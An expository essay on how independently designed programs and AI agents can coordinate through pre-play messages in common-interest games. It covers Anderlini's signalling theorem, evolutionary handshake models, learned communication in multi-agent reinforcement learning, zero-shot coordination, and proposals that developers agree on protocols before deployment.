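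With simple programs, the order matters even less, because a designer writes the message and the rule for acting at the same time, before the game begins. The designer's choice depends on how likely the other program is to cooperate after receiving a promise. If the designer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it will cooperate and a 10 per cent chance that it will defect, a program that promises to cooperate and does so has an expected payoff of 8.1, while one that makes the promise and defects has an expected payoff of 7.9. At 85 per cent, the expected payoffs are 7.65 for keeping the promise and 7.85 for breaking it.

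## The view that programs can signal cooperation without a shared language

Farrell and Rabin's two colleagues can arrange a lunch because they both speak English. Anderlini asks what two programs could achieve with messages that have no agreed meaning. The answer is a theorem about common-interest games, circulated as a working paper from 1990 and published in 1999. It covers both the matching game and Aumann's game. The program receiving a message doesn't need to understand it. If hardly any defecting program would send a certain message, receiving it is evidence that the sender will cooperate. This differs from computer scientists' theories of how programs without a common language can come to understand each other.

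### Players as programs

Each player in the model is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer program. It is a finite list of instructions that runs with unlimited time and memory. Under Church's thesis, which mathematicians generally accept, a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that follows exact rules and finishes in a finite number of steps. Restricting the players to Turing machines therefore rules out only strategies that no program could follow.

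Since a program is a finite string of symbols, one can list all programs from shortest to longest, with those of equal length in alphabetical order. Each program's number is its place in the list. Messages are also whole numbers, with no upper limit. A program outputs its message when given a special start symbol, and its action when given the other program's message.

Anderlini calls a program cooperative if it takes the cooperative action after every possible message, and non-cooperative otherwise. Even the honest program from the previous section is non-cooperative by this strict standard, because it defects after receiving "D".

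Some programs run forever without producing an output, and no general procedure can identify them all. The model allows programs that always halt and programs that never do, but not programs that halt on only some inputs. A program that never halts is a bad choice, because some halting program gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

### A small chance of some other program

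Suppose that in equilibrium both programs always send the message 4. Bayes' rule is then undefined after any other message, such as 18. Anderlini solves this with trembles, meaning that the listener faces the equilibrium program with probability 1 − ε and a program drawn from a distribution P with a small probability ε. Anderlini and Sabourian (1997), in *Cooperation and Computability in N-Player Games*, suggest that such trembles can be read as mistakes in choosing a program or as the other players' uncertainty about who a player is and what motivates it.

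Trembles alone do not remove the bad equilibrium. If P makes defection likely after every message, a listener still does best to ignore messages and defect. The theorem therefore puts three conditions on P:

- A program can compute the probability of each program that P includes.
- A program can list all the non-cooperative programs that P includes, and another can list all the rest. It follows that a program can compute the total probability of the non-cooperative ones as accurately as anyone likes.
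- P gives a positive probability to every program in a certain infinite set of signalling programs, which Anderlini calls R*.

A pair of programs is an equilibrium if each is a best reply to a mixture of the other program, with probability 1 − ε, and the trembles, with probability ε. According to the theorem, if ε is small enough, both players get the efficient payoff in every such equilibrium.

### A message that defectors are unlikely to send

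In one supposed equilibrium, both programs send 4 and then defect. Player 1 could switch to a signalling program that uses P, the distribution of trembles for player 1, and x, a whole number that sets how precise the signal is.

1. The program goes through the non-cooperative programs in P, adding up their probabilities. It stops when those it has not yet listed have a total probability below 1/x of its own. This takes a finite number of steps, because the remaining probability shrinks towards zero.
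2. It runs each listed program to find out what message that program would send.
3. It adds up all these messages, the equilibrium message and 1, and sends the total. The total is larger than any of the messages, so it differs from them all.
4. It cooperates, whatever message comes back.

For example, if the equilibrium message is 4 and the listed programs would send 2, 0, 7, 0, 1 and 3, the signalling program sends 18.

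On receiving 18, player 2 can rule out the equilibrium program and every listed program. Let s be the probability that P gives to the signalling program, and t the total probability of the non-cooperative programs that send 18. None of those is on the list, so t is less than s/x. By Bayes' rule, the probability that player 1 will cooperate is at least

s / (s + t) > s / (s + s/x) = x / (x + 1)

This inference is equally strong whether trembles happen once in a hundred games or once in a billion. Only a tremble could have produced the message, so ε multiplies both s and t and cancels out.

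The listener should cooperate if x/(x + 1) is at least the threshold belief p*, or equivalently, in the notation of the threshold formula, if x is at least (d − b)/(a − c). This ratio is 2/3 in the matching game, so x = 1 is enough. It is 7 in Aumann's game, so x = 7 is enough, because the listener's belief is then strictly above 7/8.

The table below shows an example in which P assigns the signalling program a probability of 0.01 and the non-cooperative programs probabilities of 0.3, 0.15, 0.075 and so on, halving each time.

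| | Matching game | Aumann's game |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold belief | 2/5 | 7/8 |
| Smallest sufficient x | 1 | 7 |
| Guaranteed belief after the signal | above 1/2 | above 7/8 |
| Programs to list and run in the illustration | 6 | 9 |
| Lowest possible belief in the illustration | 0.516 | 0.895 |

Anderlini credits the economist Andreu Mas-Colell with observing that riskier efficient equilibria need more complex messages. When the threshold is higher, the program must exclude more of the possible defectors, so it must compute longer before choosing a message.

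Player 2's program must be a best reply after every message that has a positive probability, and 18 is now such a message. Player 2's program must therefore cooperate after receiving 18, so player 1 could have obtained the efficient payoff by sending it. In Aumann's game, the signalling program has an expected payoff of at least 9(1 − ε), while an equilibrium program that misses the efficient outcome gets at most 8(1 − ε) + 9ε. The first amount is larger whenever ε is below 1/10, so the supposed equilibrium is not an equilibrium. The corresponding limit in the matching game is 1/4. Both limits assume that payoffs against programs that never halt stay within the range of the original table.

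The players need not use the signalling program in the equilibria that remain, as long as either could switch to it. For example, two programs that both send 0 and cooperate after every message can be in equilibrium, although neither lists or runs anything.

### A program that needs its own number

The signalling program first compares other programs' probabilities with its own. But P assigns probabilities to program numbers, and a program's number depends on its text. If a programmer writes the program's probability into its text, this changes its number and may change the probability too.

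Anderlini avoids this circularity by using a consequence of the recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation. For any computable procedure that takes a program number and some other input, there is a program, with some number k, that behaves exactly as the procedure would if its first input were k. A program can therefore use its own number in a calculation, much as some short programs print their own text. Anderlini applies this result to the four steps above, treating the program's number as the first input, and obtains a program that carries out those steps using its own number.

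The procedure has five other blanks. Three are for programs that describe P: one computes the individual probabilities, one lists the non-cooperative programs, and one approximates their total probability. The other two are for the equilibrium message and x. Each way of filling these blanks produces one program, and R* is the set of all such programs. Since P must include all of R*, it always includes the signalling program built for P itself. Some ways of filling the blanks make no sense and produce programs that run for ever, so the model cannot exclude programs that never halt.

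### The deceiver that copies the signal

Aumann's objection seems to apply here too, because a player who means to defect in his game would also want to send 18. Earlier work by McAfee and Howard, which Anderlini discusses, prevents such deception by requiring every program to state its own number truthfully. Programs can then cooperate with exact copies of themselves, even in the prisoner's dilemma. In Anderlini's model, programs may send any number, so his result does not extend to the prisoner's dilemma.

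A simple deceiver has the number 18 written into its text, sends it and then defects. If P makes this program likely enough, the signalling program will list it, run it and choose a different number. A cleverer deceiver contains a copy of the signalling program, runs the copy to find the right message, sends that message and defects. If the signalling program listed this deceiver, it would have to run the deceiver, which would run the signalling program, which would run the deceiver again, and neither would ever send a message.

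Yet the proof guarantees that the signalling program halts whenever P meets the conditions. Any such P must therefore exclude the cleverer deceiver or give it less than 1/x of the probability it gives the signalling program, which is less than a seventh in Aumann's game, where x = 7.

A listener might reasonably think that the deceiver is as likely as the signalling program, since the two texts are almost the same. If no other program sent the message, that listener would expect cooperation with probability 1/2 and would defect in Aumann's game. The conditions on P exclude this belief, but the theorem does not show that it is mistaken. Excluding it is easier to defend in the matching game, because a defector there has no reason to deceive.

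The conditions look mild by one measure, because Anderlini shows that any distribution over programs can be approximated by one that meets them, with an arbitrarily small difference in the probability of every program. But the listener's belief after a rare message depends on the ratio between two very small probabilities, and a tiny change in either can reverse which is larger. Anderlini also warns that the measure is misleading in one respect, because any distribution that meets the conditions must leave out infinitely many non-cooperative programs and infinitely many of the others.

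### Signalling through moves instead of messages

Anderlini and Sabourian (1995), in *Cooperation and Effective Computability*, apply the same technique to two players who repeat a common-interest game forever. The players have no separate message stage, so their early moves serve as messages. In each early round, the signalling program runs another non-cooperative program to find its move at that point, then makes a different move. After enough rounds, it cooperates forever. The players care only about their long-run average payoff, which a finite number of bad rounds does not change. As the trembles become rare, only the efficient payoffs remain.

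If each player has only two actions, doing something else may mean cooperating, which could look like the end of the signal. The signalling program can avoid this by signalling only every second round and defecting in between, so that two cooperative moves in a row mark the end.

Aumann and Sorin had reached a similar result in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (1989), with trembles that included only strategies with limited memory. They say the result requires common interests, because players who prefer different efficient outcomes disagree over which one to reach.

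Evans and Thomas (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment*, object that the repeated-game result depends on which beliefs the theorist allows. They give each program an "alter ego", which behaves the same way as long as the other player keeps to the bad equilibrium but punishes that player for ever after any departure from it. If the trembles make each alter ego much more likely than the original program, player 1 cannot persuade player 2 that cooperating is safe as long as player 2 keeps to the bad equilibrium, because player 1's alter ego would have made the same moves.

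Their example adds to the matching game a third action that always gives the opponent 0. Each equilibrium program plays the action that yields 2 each, and switches to the third action forever if the other player plays anything else. Both players get about 2 per round instead of 3, even though the trembles still include all the cooperative programs.

Anderlini and Sabourian's original theorem excludes alter egos because it allows only programs that halt after every history of play or after none. An alter ego of a program that never halts may halt after only some histories, giving no output while the other player keeps to the bad equilibrium and punishing that player for departing from it. In *Cooperation and non-halting strategies*, Anderlini and Sabourian (1999) call an unpublished version of this criticism misleading and present a modified model in which cooperation survives even with programs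 that halt after only some histories.

Evans and Thomas still hold that a theorist who lets a player suspect that the other is running a certain program should also let that player suspect its alter ego, a small modification of the same code. They don't claim that a rational player must suspect the alter ego. For programs with unrelated designers, their position seems the stronger one, because a listener can't know that the other designer didn't make the modification.

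They also show that punishment can work where reassurance fails. Every equilibrium is approximately efficient if the trembles include a program that cooperates but punishes every lapse so severely that a persistent defector's average payoff falls towards zero. This holds when a player can punish as effectively with a definite action as by randomising, but such punishment does not help in a single game.

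### More than two players

In a two-player game, one player only has to convince the other, but in a larger game a player may need to be sure of everybody else before cooperating. Anderlini and Sabourian extend the repeated-game result to any finite number of players by having them signal in turn. They prove it by working backwards from the last player, who does best to cooperate once all the others are almost certain to cooperate. The second-to-last player can therefore secure the efficient payoff by signalling, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier player, back to the first.

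The trembles must be independent across players. Suppose that, in a game with three players, nearly all the probability falls on combinations with exactly one cooperative program. Evidence that player 1 is cooperative is then also evidence that player 2 is not. When player 2 signals in turn, that signal undoes the effect of player 1's, and player 3 may never be confident enough that both are cooperative. The opposite kind of correlation, with nearly all the probability on combinations with two cooperative programs, would help because signals would reinforce each other. Independence is a real restriction because several programs built on the same faulty component could have correlated trembles.

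The result fails when there are infinitely many players. Anderlini and Sabourian consider a game in which cooperating pays only if everyone cooperates. After any finite number of rounds, only finitely many players can have shown that they are not running their equilibrium programs. If the equilibrium programs always defect, each player still expects almost everyone else to defect, so defecting is the best response. Universal defection is therefore an equilibrium after every history, whatever the trembles are and whether or not the players are computable. In theory, the problem does not arise with finitely many players, though each added player makes the signalling take longer.

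### What a builder can use

Suppose two companies have read the theorem, and each must write a program to play Aumann's game once. The theorem describes pairs of programs that are already in equilibrium, but not how the companies can arrive at such a pair.

To build the signalling program, company A needs to know the distribution P, which describes what company B's program should expect if A's program is not the equilibrium one. A must also know which message B expects from the equilibrium program. Neither the payoff table nor the theorem provides this information.

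If A gets either of them wrong, the signal can fail. Suppose A's estimate of P leads it to send 18, but B designed its program for a different P, in which a common defecting program sends 18. B's program then defects, and the companies get 0 and 8. Sending a larger number would not solve the problem, because Anderlini shows that trembles that meet all the conditions can give almost any probability to any program, including one that sends a chosen number and then defects. So for any message, there is a permitted P under which the listener should defect after receiving it. Although the theorem provides a message that works for each P, no single message works for all of them.

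Agreeing on P would not be enough either. The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists for at least one choice of trembles, which may not be the companies' choice. Anderlini proves existence using trembles that contain only the programs in R*, all of which either cooperate or never halt, so cooperating is a best reply to everything that might happen. Anderlini calls this argument unsatisfactory and shows that permitted trembles can also include many non-cooperative programs, but doesn't prove that an equilibrium exists for every permitted choice of trembles.

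Even when a best reply exists, a designer may have no method for finding it. Anderlini and Sabourian warn that choosing an optimal Turing machine may not be computable. Nachbar and Zame prove a stronger result in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996). In many repeated games where players value later payoffs less, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some programs have no best reply that any program could carry out. Their theorem does not cover a single game with a message stage, though a similar problem might arise there.

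A real program also has limits that a Turing machine lacks. Signalling involves running other programs to the end, and the theorem sets no bound on how long they take or how large the resulting message is. A program with a deadline might have to stop before it has excluded enough defectors, and a listener could not tell from the number alone how far it had got.

Two companies could in principle agree on a numbering of programs, a distribution P and an equilibrium message, but it would be easier to agree that "1" means "I will cooperate". In Aumann's game, they would still have to decide whether to believe that message.

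Anderlini and Sabourian prefer to interpret their equilibria as the states in which a population of programs settles after a long process of learning or evolution. They find it unrealistic to interpret them as designers' choices, and the best choice may not be computable. Even on their interpretation, the signal differs from a secret handshake, because it is evidence for any listener who knows the trembles. The paper assumes the process of learning or evolution instead of modelling it, and two programs that meet only once have not gone through one.

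## The view that agents should learn the convention by repeated play

Other economists have modelled the long process of learning or evolution that Anderlini and Sabourian take for granted. In these models, members of a population play the same game repeatedly with changing partners, and strategies that earn more become more common. Software could go through something similar if companies copied successful programs or trained agents on millions of practice games. Two programs might then already share a convention when they met for a game that counted.

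Repeated play without messages does not reliably lead to the better equilibrium. Banerjee and Weibull (2000), in *Neutrally Stable Outcomes in Cheap-Talk Coordination Games*, cite several models of social evolution that select the risk-dominant equilibrium. That equilibrium is efficient in the matching game, but in Aumann's game it is the one that gives each player 7.

### The secret handshake

Suppose that everyone in a population playing the matching game sends "0" and defects whatever message they receive, so they all get 2. A newcomer who cooperates gets 0, so cooperation cannot spread. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, solved this problem with the secret handshake, which Demichelis and Weibull later combined with a preference for honesty. The newcomers send "1" and cooperate only with others who send it, so they get 2 against the old population and 3 against one another.

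If the newcomers make up a share e of the population, they average 3e + 2(1 − e), or 2 + e, while the others average 2. The newcomers' share therefore grows.

The newcomers' share grows slowly at first because they rarely meet one another. Many evolutionary models use the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to the difference between its payoff and the population average. Here the average is 2 + e², so the newcomers' share grows at the rate e²(1 − e). A group that starts at 0.1 per cent of the population takes about ten times as long to reach one half as a group that starts at 1 per cent.

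### Populations with no spare message

The handshake requires a message that nobody else sends. If members of the old population each toss a coin to choose between "0" and "1" and always defect, newcomers cannot recognise one another. But this protection can break down, because the old agents do just as well if they always send "0". If enough of them happen to do so, newcomers can use "1" as a handshake.

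Schlag's *When Does Evolution Lead to Efficiency in Communication Games?* (1994) describes a population that blocks newcomers more effectively. Its members send "0" or "1" with equal probability, then defect if the two messages are the same and cooperate if they differ. In the matching game, they get 2 or 3 with equal probability, an average of 2.5.

Newcomers could try to free a message by always sending "0" and otherwise behaving like everyone else. They would still average 2.5 against the old population, but only 2 against one another, because their messages would always match. Newcomers who always sent "0" and always cooperated would get 3 against one another but average only 1.5 against the old population. They would do better than the others only if they made up more than 40 per cent of the population. Schlag calls this "lock in".

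Banerjee and Weibull generalise the example to any number of messages. If the members of a population use n messages equally often, and defect only when their messages are the same, they average 3 − 1/n in the matching game and 9 − 2/n in Aumann's game. With ten messages, the averages are 2.9 and 8.8. In games with two actions, a large vocabulary can therefore remove nearly all of the inefficiency.

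A spare message does not always help newcomers either. Suppose the population uses two of three messages in this way and defects against anyone who sends the third. If newcomers who use the third message as a handshake make up a share e of the population, they average 2 + e while the others average 2.5 − 0.5e, so the newcomers do worse until their share reaches a third.

Reactions to the unsent message may drift, as in Demichelis and Weibull's model, until the population no longer punishes it. Banerjee and Weibull think this could happen in the very long run but is unlikely in the medium run. Their criterion, neutral stability, therefore requires only that no small group of newcomers could do better immediately.

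### Two ways to free a message

Karl Wärneryd's 1991 model, discussed by Schlag and by Banerjee and Weibull, guarantees a spare message by ruling out randomising. If everyone uses the same definite strategy, the population sends only one message. A definite response to a new message also can't punish newcomers enough in the matching game. If the population defects on receiving the new message, newcomers can get 2 by defecting too, and if it cooperates, they can get 3 by cooperating. The population could hold newcomers below 2 only by randomising. For example, if its members cooperated with probability 2/5, a newcomer would expect 1.2 from either action. Wärneryd shows that in games like the matching game, a definite strategy is neutrally stable only if it earns the highest payoff.

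A population of deterministic programs can still get locked in. If half of them always send "0", half always send "1", and all cooperate only with programs that send the other message, the population behaves like Schlag's coin-tossers. Banerjee and Weibull make the same point about animals and people, whose feathers or clothes can take the place of random messages.

In Kim and Sobel's *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication* (1995), a message can fall out of use by chance. The population has two roles, and members of one role play only against members of the other. After each round, one member may switch to any strategy that would earn at least as much against the current population. Since the new strategy need not earn more, behaviour can drift even when everyone is doing equally well.

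Schlag's population breaks down when there are two roles. A player in the first role who switches from "1" to "0" still averages 2.5 and never plays against others who made the same switch. As more first-role players switch, players in the second role do better by sending "1". Eventually everyone in the first role can be sending "0" and everyone in the second "1", so their messages always differ and they all get 3.

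A population that sends only "0" and always defects can also escape:

1. Players in the second role drift towards cooperating whenever they receive the unsent message "1".
2. A player in the first role switches to sending "1" and cooperating, and gets 3 instead of 2.
3. The rest of the first role follows, and everyone in the second role gets 3 too.

Kim and Sobel prove that two messages are enough for the players of any common-interest game to reach the efficient payoff with probability one and stay there, even if only one role can send messages. With a single population instead of two roles, their result requires at least two messages per member, so that each member always has an unused message.

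They also warn that a population could remain at an inefficient outcome for a long time. The path in their proof requires everyone in one role to change while nobody in the other does, and Schlag objects that the probability of this approaches zero as the population grows. Schlag's own model of two large populations also leads to efficiency, but through rare newcomers instead of chance. Having two roles may suit trading agents, where buyers meet only sellers, but programs that might meet any other program form a single population and can get stuck at an inefficient outcome.

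### Copying the handshake in Aumann's game

A defector who copies the handshake gets 0 instead of 2 against the newcomers in the matching game, but 8 instead of 7 in Aumann's game. If newcomers make up a share e of the population and these copycats a share f, the newcomers average 7 + 2e − 7f and the copycats 7 + e. The newcomers do better only if e is more than 7f, which means that more than seven in eight of those who send the signal must cooperate. A single listener faces the same threshold.

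The handshake can therefore succeed if the newcomers spread before anyone copies them. Amaya (2004), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Pre-Play Communication and Efficiency in Games*, argues that copying may well come first. In Amaya's model, players are slow to change which actions they can take but quick to change their messages and their responses to messages, just as a manufacturer rarely builds or closes a factory but can quickly change what it tells other firms. A population that can only defect copies any new signal at once, so the newcomers never separate themselves from it.

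Amaya finds that the inefficient outcome is unstable if and only if a promise to cooperate is self-signalling. Amaya's example of a stable inefficient outcome has the payoffs of Aumann's game. Making cooperation less risky does not change the result. If mutual cooperation yielded 50 instead of 9, the probability of the other player cooperating that makes cooperation worthwhile would fall from 7/8 to 1/7, but a defector would still gain by being mistaken for a cooperator. Amaya thus draws much the same distinction as Aumann, without assuming that anyone reasons about the speaker's motives.

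Copying is an even greater problem when defecting is always the better reply. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,500 players who could send a cooperative signal or stay silent before such a game. On networks where each player had about four neighbours, cooperation peaked when players tried a random strategy in about one of every thousand updates. These random trials helped cooperators form compact clusters. When everyone could meet everyone else, cooperation failed completely without random trials and rose only trivially with them. The players do not share a common interest in this game, so the result does not apply directly to Aumann's game, but it is further evidence that who meets whom can matter as much as the messages.

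### Why a trained agent may ignore messages

Machine-learning researchers usually train agents instead of waiting for a population to evolve. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that brought higher rewards. To add a message channel, researchers give each agent a second output, which the other agent receives before it acts.

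Garrido-Merchán explains why agents may never learn to use the channel. The reward does not depend directly on the message, so training can improve what a speaker sends only through the listener's response. Suppose that two agents in the matching game have learned to defect after either message, except that they cooperate at random 5 per cent of the time. The speaker gets the same average reward whichever message it sends, so it cannot learn which to send. The listener's expected reward after either message is 0.15 for cooperating and 1.9 for defecting, so training keeps it defecting. Cooperating would earn more only if the other agent cooperated more than 40 per cent of the time after one of the messages.

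This is the babbling equilibrium of the extended game, so the training algorithm has worked correctly. To check whether two agents have reached it, a designer can measure how much the speaker's messages reveal about what it knows and how much changing a message changes the listener's action. The messages may be informative even when the listener ignores them.

Agents do not always end up babbling, however. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulated a game in which a sender reports private information instead of an intended action. The sender sees one of six numbers between 0 and 1 and sends one of six messages. The receiver then picks a number, and its payoff is higher the closer that number is to the true one. The sender's payoff is highest when the receiver's number exceeds the true one by a fixed amount, called the bias. Both agents start with arbitrary estimates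 of what each choice is worth, update them after every round, and gradually stop experimenting.

Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias. Every pair of agents converged, usually in under a million rounds, and most reached an equilibrium. The messages carried more information when the bias was smaller. At intermediate levels of bias, they carried as much as in the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative one. Above a bias of 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium.

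These results are encouraging for simple agents whose messages have no meaning at the start. But the sender and receiver trained together throughout, so the simulations do not test whether a sender from one run could communicate with a receiver from another.

### A rule that finds the efficient outcome

Some learning rules are guaranteed to find the best outcome. *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2025) describes one in which agents never see one another's actions or payoffs and exchange only a 0 or a 1 after each round. The designer first scales all payoffs to below 1 and chooses a number ε between 0 and 1 for all agents to use.

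1. During a fixed number of trial rounds, each agent chooses its actions at random.
2. After each round, an agent whose payoff u is above a set minimum broadcasts 1 with probability ε^(1 − u). Otherwise it broadcasts 0. A higher payoff makes a 1 more likely.
3. If every agent broadcasts 1, each adds a point to the action it has just taken.
4. After the trial rounds, each agent always plays the action with the most points.

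For example, dividing the payoffs of the matching game by 4 makes mutual cooperation worth 0.75 and mutual defection 0.5. With ε set to 1/16 and the minimum to 0, each agent broadcasts 1 with probability 1/2 after mutual cooperation, so both do a quarter of the time. Each broadcasts 1 with probability 1/4 after mutual defection, so both do one time in sixteen. Neither broadcasts 1 after a mismatch. In 1,600 trial rounds, each of the four combinations occurs about 400 times, so cooperating earns about 100 points and defecting about 25, and both agents then cooperate.

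The rule works in Aumann's game too. With payoffs divided by 10 and the same ε, cooperating earns about 230 points in 1,600 rounds and defecting earns about 76. The risk of cooperating alone doesn't affect this result, because the agents choose at random during the trial rounds.

In general, if each payoff is above its minimum, all n agents broadcast 1 with probability ε^(n − W), where W is the sum of their payoffs. The outcome with the highest total payoff therefore receives the most points. The proof requires a single best outcome and a small enough ε, since otherwise several worse outcomes that share an action could together give that action more points. Under these conditions, the expected total loss from not playing the best outcome grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. For a million rounds of the scaled matching game, the formula behind this guarantee gives roughly 16,000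 trial rounds.

Kiremitci and colleagues also tested their rule in games with ten agents and two actions each. In one game where agents could find the best outcome with this rule, agents using an earlier rule without messages almost never played it, even over ten billion rounds, and their total payoff averaged about 11 per cent below the best possible.

The outcome with the highest total payoff is not always an equilibrium, although it is in both of the games here. If the agents can see one another's actions, they can use a variant in which an agent may broadcast 1 only when its action was a best reply. This variant leads to the best equilibrium in which no agent randomizes, if one exists. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) considers agents whose communication links can fail. Its test game has seven agents, 2,187 combinations of actions and three equilibria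 with different total payoffs. The combination with the highest total is not an equilibrium. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) covers games in which actions also affect the situation the players face next.

These methods assume that all agents run the same procedure. They must use the same ε, finish their trial rounds at the same time, and interpret a broadcast of 1 the same way. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) similarly assumes that all players follow a related rule, which then leads to the highest total payoff in the long run. Two independently designed agents that play only once have no common procedure or trial rounds.

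### Why agents from separate runs misunderstand each other

Self-play avoids the first of these problems because each agent trains with a copy of itself. But the convention it produces can depend on chance events early in training. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with a sender that sees whether the state is A or B, which are equally likely, and a receiver that must choose the matching action. Both get 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise.

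Without messages, the sender and receiver average 0.5. With two symbols, they can get 1 every time by using the first for A and the second for B, or the other way round. If the sender happens to use the first symbol in state A and the receiver chooses A, both receive a reward and become more likely to repeat those choices. Repetition can turn this accident into a rule, and a different accident at the start of another run can lead to the opposite rule.

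In cross-play, a researcher pairs agents from separate runs. If each run is equally likely to have learned either code, these pairs score 0.5 on average, no better than guessing.

With more symbols, a learned code can be worse than none. Suppose that sender and receiver in Condorelli and Furlan's game have no bias and that each training run produces a perfect code. There are 720 ways to assign six messages to six numbers. If each is equally likely, a receiver paired with a sender from another run will, on average, read only one message in six correctly, even though both runs score perfectly in self-play. Its average squared error will be 7/30, twice the 7/60 it would get by ignoring the messages and always choosing 0.5.

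### Training for unfamiliar partners

Zero-shot coordination is the task of playing well with an unfamiliar partner. Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, addresses the part of this problem that comes from arbitrary labels. Garrido-Merchán describes the method as training an agent with partners whose strategies have been relabelled by a random symmetry of the game, which is a change of labels that leaves the payoffs the same.

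Farrell and Rabin's eatery game shows the effect if meeting at the station is worth 2 to each player instead of 1. Agents trained together by ordinary self-play can settle on any of the three good eateries and score 3. But two agents trained separately will choose the same eatery only a third of the time, so they average 1. Under Other-Play, an agent that goes to Eatery 2 finds its partner at each good eatery equally often, so it also averages 1. No symmetry swaps the station with a good eatery, so an agent that goes to the station always meets its partner and gets 2. Agents from separate Other-Play runs should therefore all choose the station.

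With the original payoff of 1, the station and the good eateries would tie under Other-Play. One run might produce an agent that picks the station and another an agent that picks an eatery, in which case the first would get −2 and the second 0. So two designers who both use Other-Play may still need a common rule for breaking ties.

The two actions in the matching game have different payoffs, so Other-Play does not treat them as interchangeable. But the symbols "0" and "1" are interchangeable, so in the example with states A and B, any code averages 0.5 once the partner's symbols are randomly relabelled. Other-Play therefore stops agents from relying on a private code, but it cannot give them a shared one. Words with a meaning outside the game can provide a shared code, and language models learn such words from human writing.

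Another approach is to train with many different partners. Garrido-Merchán states the goal in terms of a probability distribution over possible partners: the agent should have the highest average payoff against partners drawn from it. If p(k) is the probability of meeting partner k, and U(π, k) is the payoff to strategy π against that partner, the best strategy maximises

Σ p(k) U(π, k)

The sum runs over all possible partners, and the choice of distribution over them can determine the result. An agent training for Aumann's game will learn to cooperate if 90 per cent of its partners cooperate but to defect if only 80 per cent do, even if the same two kinds of partner appear in both cases.

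Two designers who choose different training partners may therefore produce agents that fail to coordinate with each other, even if each agent is the best possible for its own training. Designers cannot work out the distribution of training partners from the payoff table, just as they cannot work out the trembles in Anderlini's theorem. A choice of distribution is easier to justify when the new program will join an existing market, because the designer can observe how other programs behave there and train against them.

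The table below compares self-play with talk before a single game.

| | Self-play | Pre-play talk |
|---|---|---|
| What is repeated | The whole game, over many training rounds | At most the exchange of messages; the players act only once |
| Who the partner is | A copy of the agent | A program that may have a different maker |
| When the equilibrium is selected | During training, before the agent meets a stranger | After the players meet and before they act |
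| What a stranger must share | The convention that the training run happened to reach | The meaning of the messages and, in Aumann's game, a reason to believe them |

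## The view that designers must agree on a protocol first

Two agents can each learn a convention that works perfectly in training and still fail when they meet. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, argues that developers should therefore agree on some matters before deployment. Clifton treats deployment itself as a game in which each developer chooses an agent to deploy and the payoffs depend on how all the deployed agents behave.

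Ideally, the agents would produce the best outcome by some agreed measure of welfare, and no developer would gain by deploying a different agent. But many combinations of agents may meet both conditions. Clifton imagines two teams that each train a population of agents to behave fairly, until no other strategy can invade the population. Each team has succeeded by its own tests, but the two populations have probably settled on different equilibria, and an agent from one may do very badly against an agent from the other. Neither agent has made a mistake, so testing one alone would not reveal the problem.

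Agents can also fail because they start from different beliefs. Suppose that both programs in Aumann's game cooperate when they estimate that the other's probability of cooperating is above 7/8. If one starts with an estimate of 0.9 and the other with 0.8, the first cooperates and gets 0, while the second doesn't and gets 8. Clifton calls this the prior selection problem and illustrates it with a threat whose target doesn't know whether the threatener has committed to carrying it out.

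In the example, suppose the target loses 30 if it gives in and 100 if the threat is carried out. The target should give in if it thinks the threatener is more than 30 per cent likely to be committed. A committed threatener who believes that the target's estimate is 50 per cent will make the threat. If the estimate is really 10 per cent, the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and both get their worst outcome. This could not happen if both used the same estimate and knew it. Averaging the agents' reported estimates would not work, because the target would gain by reporting a low one. Clifton suggests that the makers agree on a way to score estimates against data that both agents can see, and have both agents use the estimate that scores best.

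Clifton considers three degrees of agreement. The makers could build a single agent together, choose a matching set of agents, or agree only on how their agents will choose equilibria and form common estimates in high-stakes encounters. A commenter on the post objects that makers who can coordinate on all this might as well deploy one agent. One reply is that makers usually have different goals, and that their agents would keep to the agreement because they would punish departures from it. In a game played once, nobody can punish a departure afterwards, so the makers need a procedure that selects outcomes that neither agent would gain by departing from.

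### Choosing a procedure is a coordination problem too

A mismatch between protocols can do much less harm than a mismatch between actions. Suppose that protocols X and Y both lead their followers to cooperate in Aumann's game, and that both tell a program to defect if its partner is not using the same protocol. Two companies that adopt the same protocol then get 9 each. If they adopt different ones, they get 7 each, the same as if both had defected without a protocol. A company can therefore expect to gain a little by adopting X even if it sees only a one in a hundred chance that the other has adopted it. Without a protocol, it would have to be 7/8 sure that the other program would cooperate before cooperating itself. This comparison assumes that programs which claim to use X actually follow it.

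Unlike their programs, the companies' engineers also share a language, can take months to discuss the matter, and need to agree only once to cover thousands of later games. A program can also support several protocols, with a rule for choosing among those that both sides support. The companies still need to agree on that rule, so the regress ends with people, in the conditions where Farrell and Rabin expect talk to work. Clifton's proposal therefore depends on their view, but applies it to the designers instead of the programs.

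### An illustrative protocol

The protocol below is an invented example, not an existing standard. Player 1 speaks first, and the programs exchange four messages in all.

1. **Recognise the partner.** Player 1 sends the protocol's name and version.
2. **Match the game.** The same message contains the payoff table and the names of the actions, taken from a published list. Player 2 replies with its own version of everything in the message, and both programs check that the two versions agree.
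3. **Select.** Each program lists the equilibria in definite actions and keeps any that give both players at least as much as every other equilibrium on the list. If there are none, the selection fails. Games in which the players prefer different equilibria need another rule.
4. **Break ties.** If several remain, each program takes the one whose action for player 1 comes first in the alphabet, and then does the same for player 2's action if necessary.
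5. **Confirm.** Player 1 names the outcome it has selected, and player 2 replies with its own selection.
6. **Stop.** That reply is the last message. A program waits one second for each message it expects and ignores any others.
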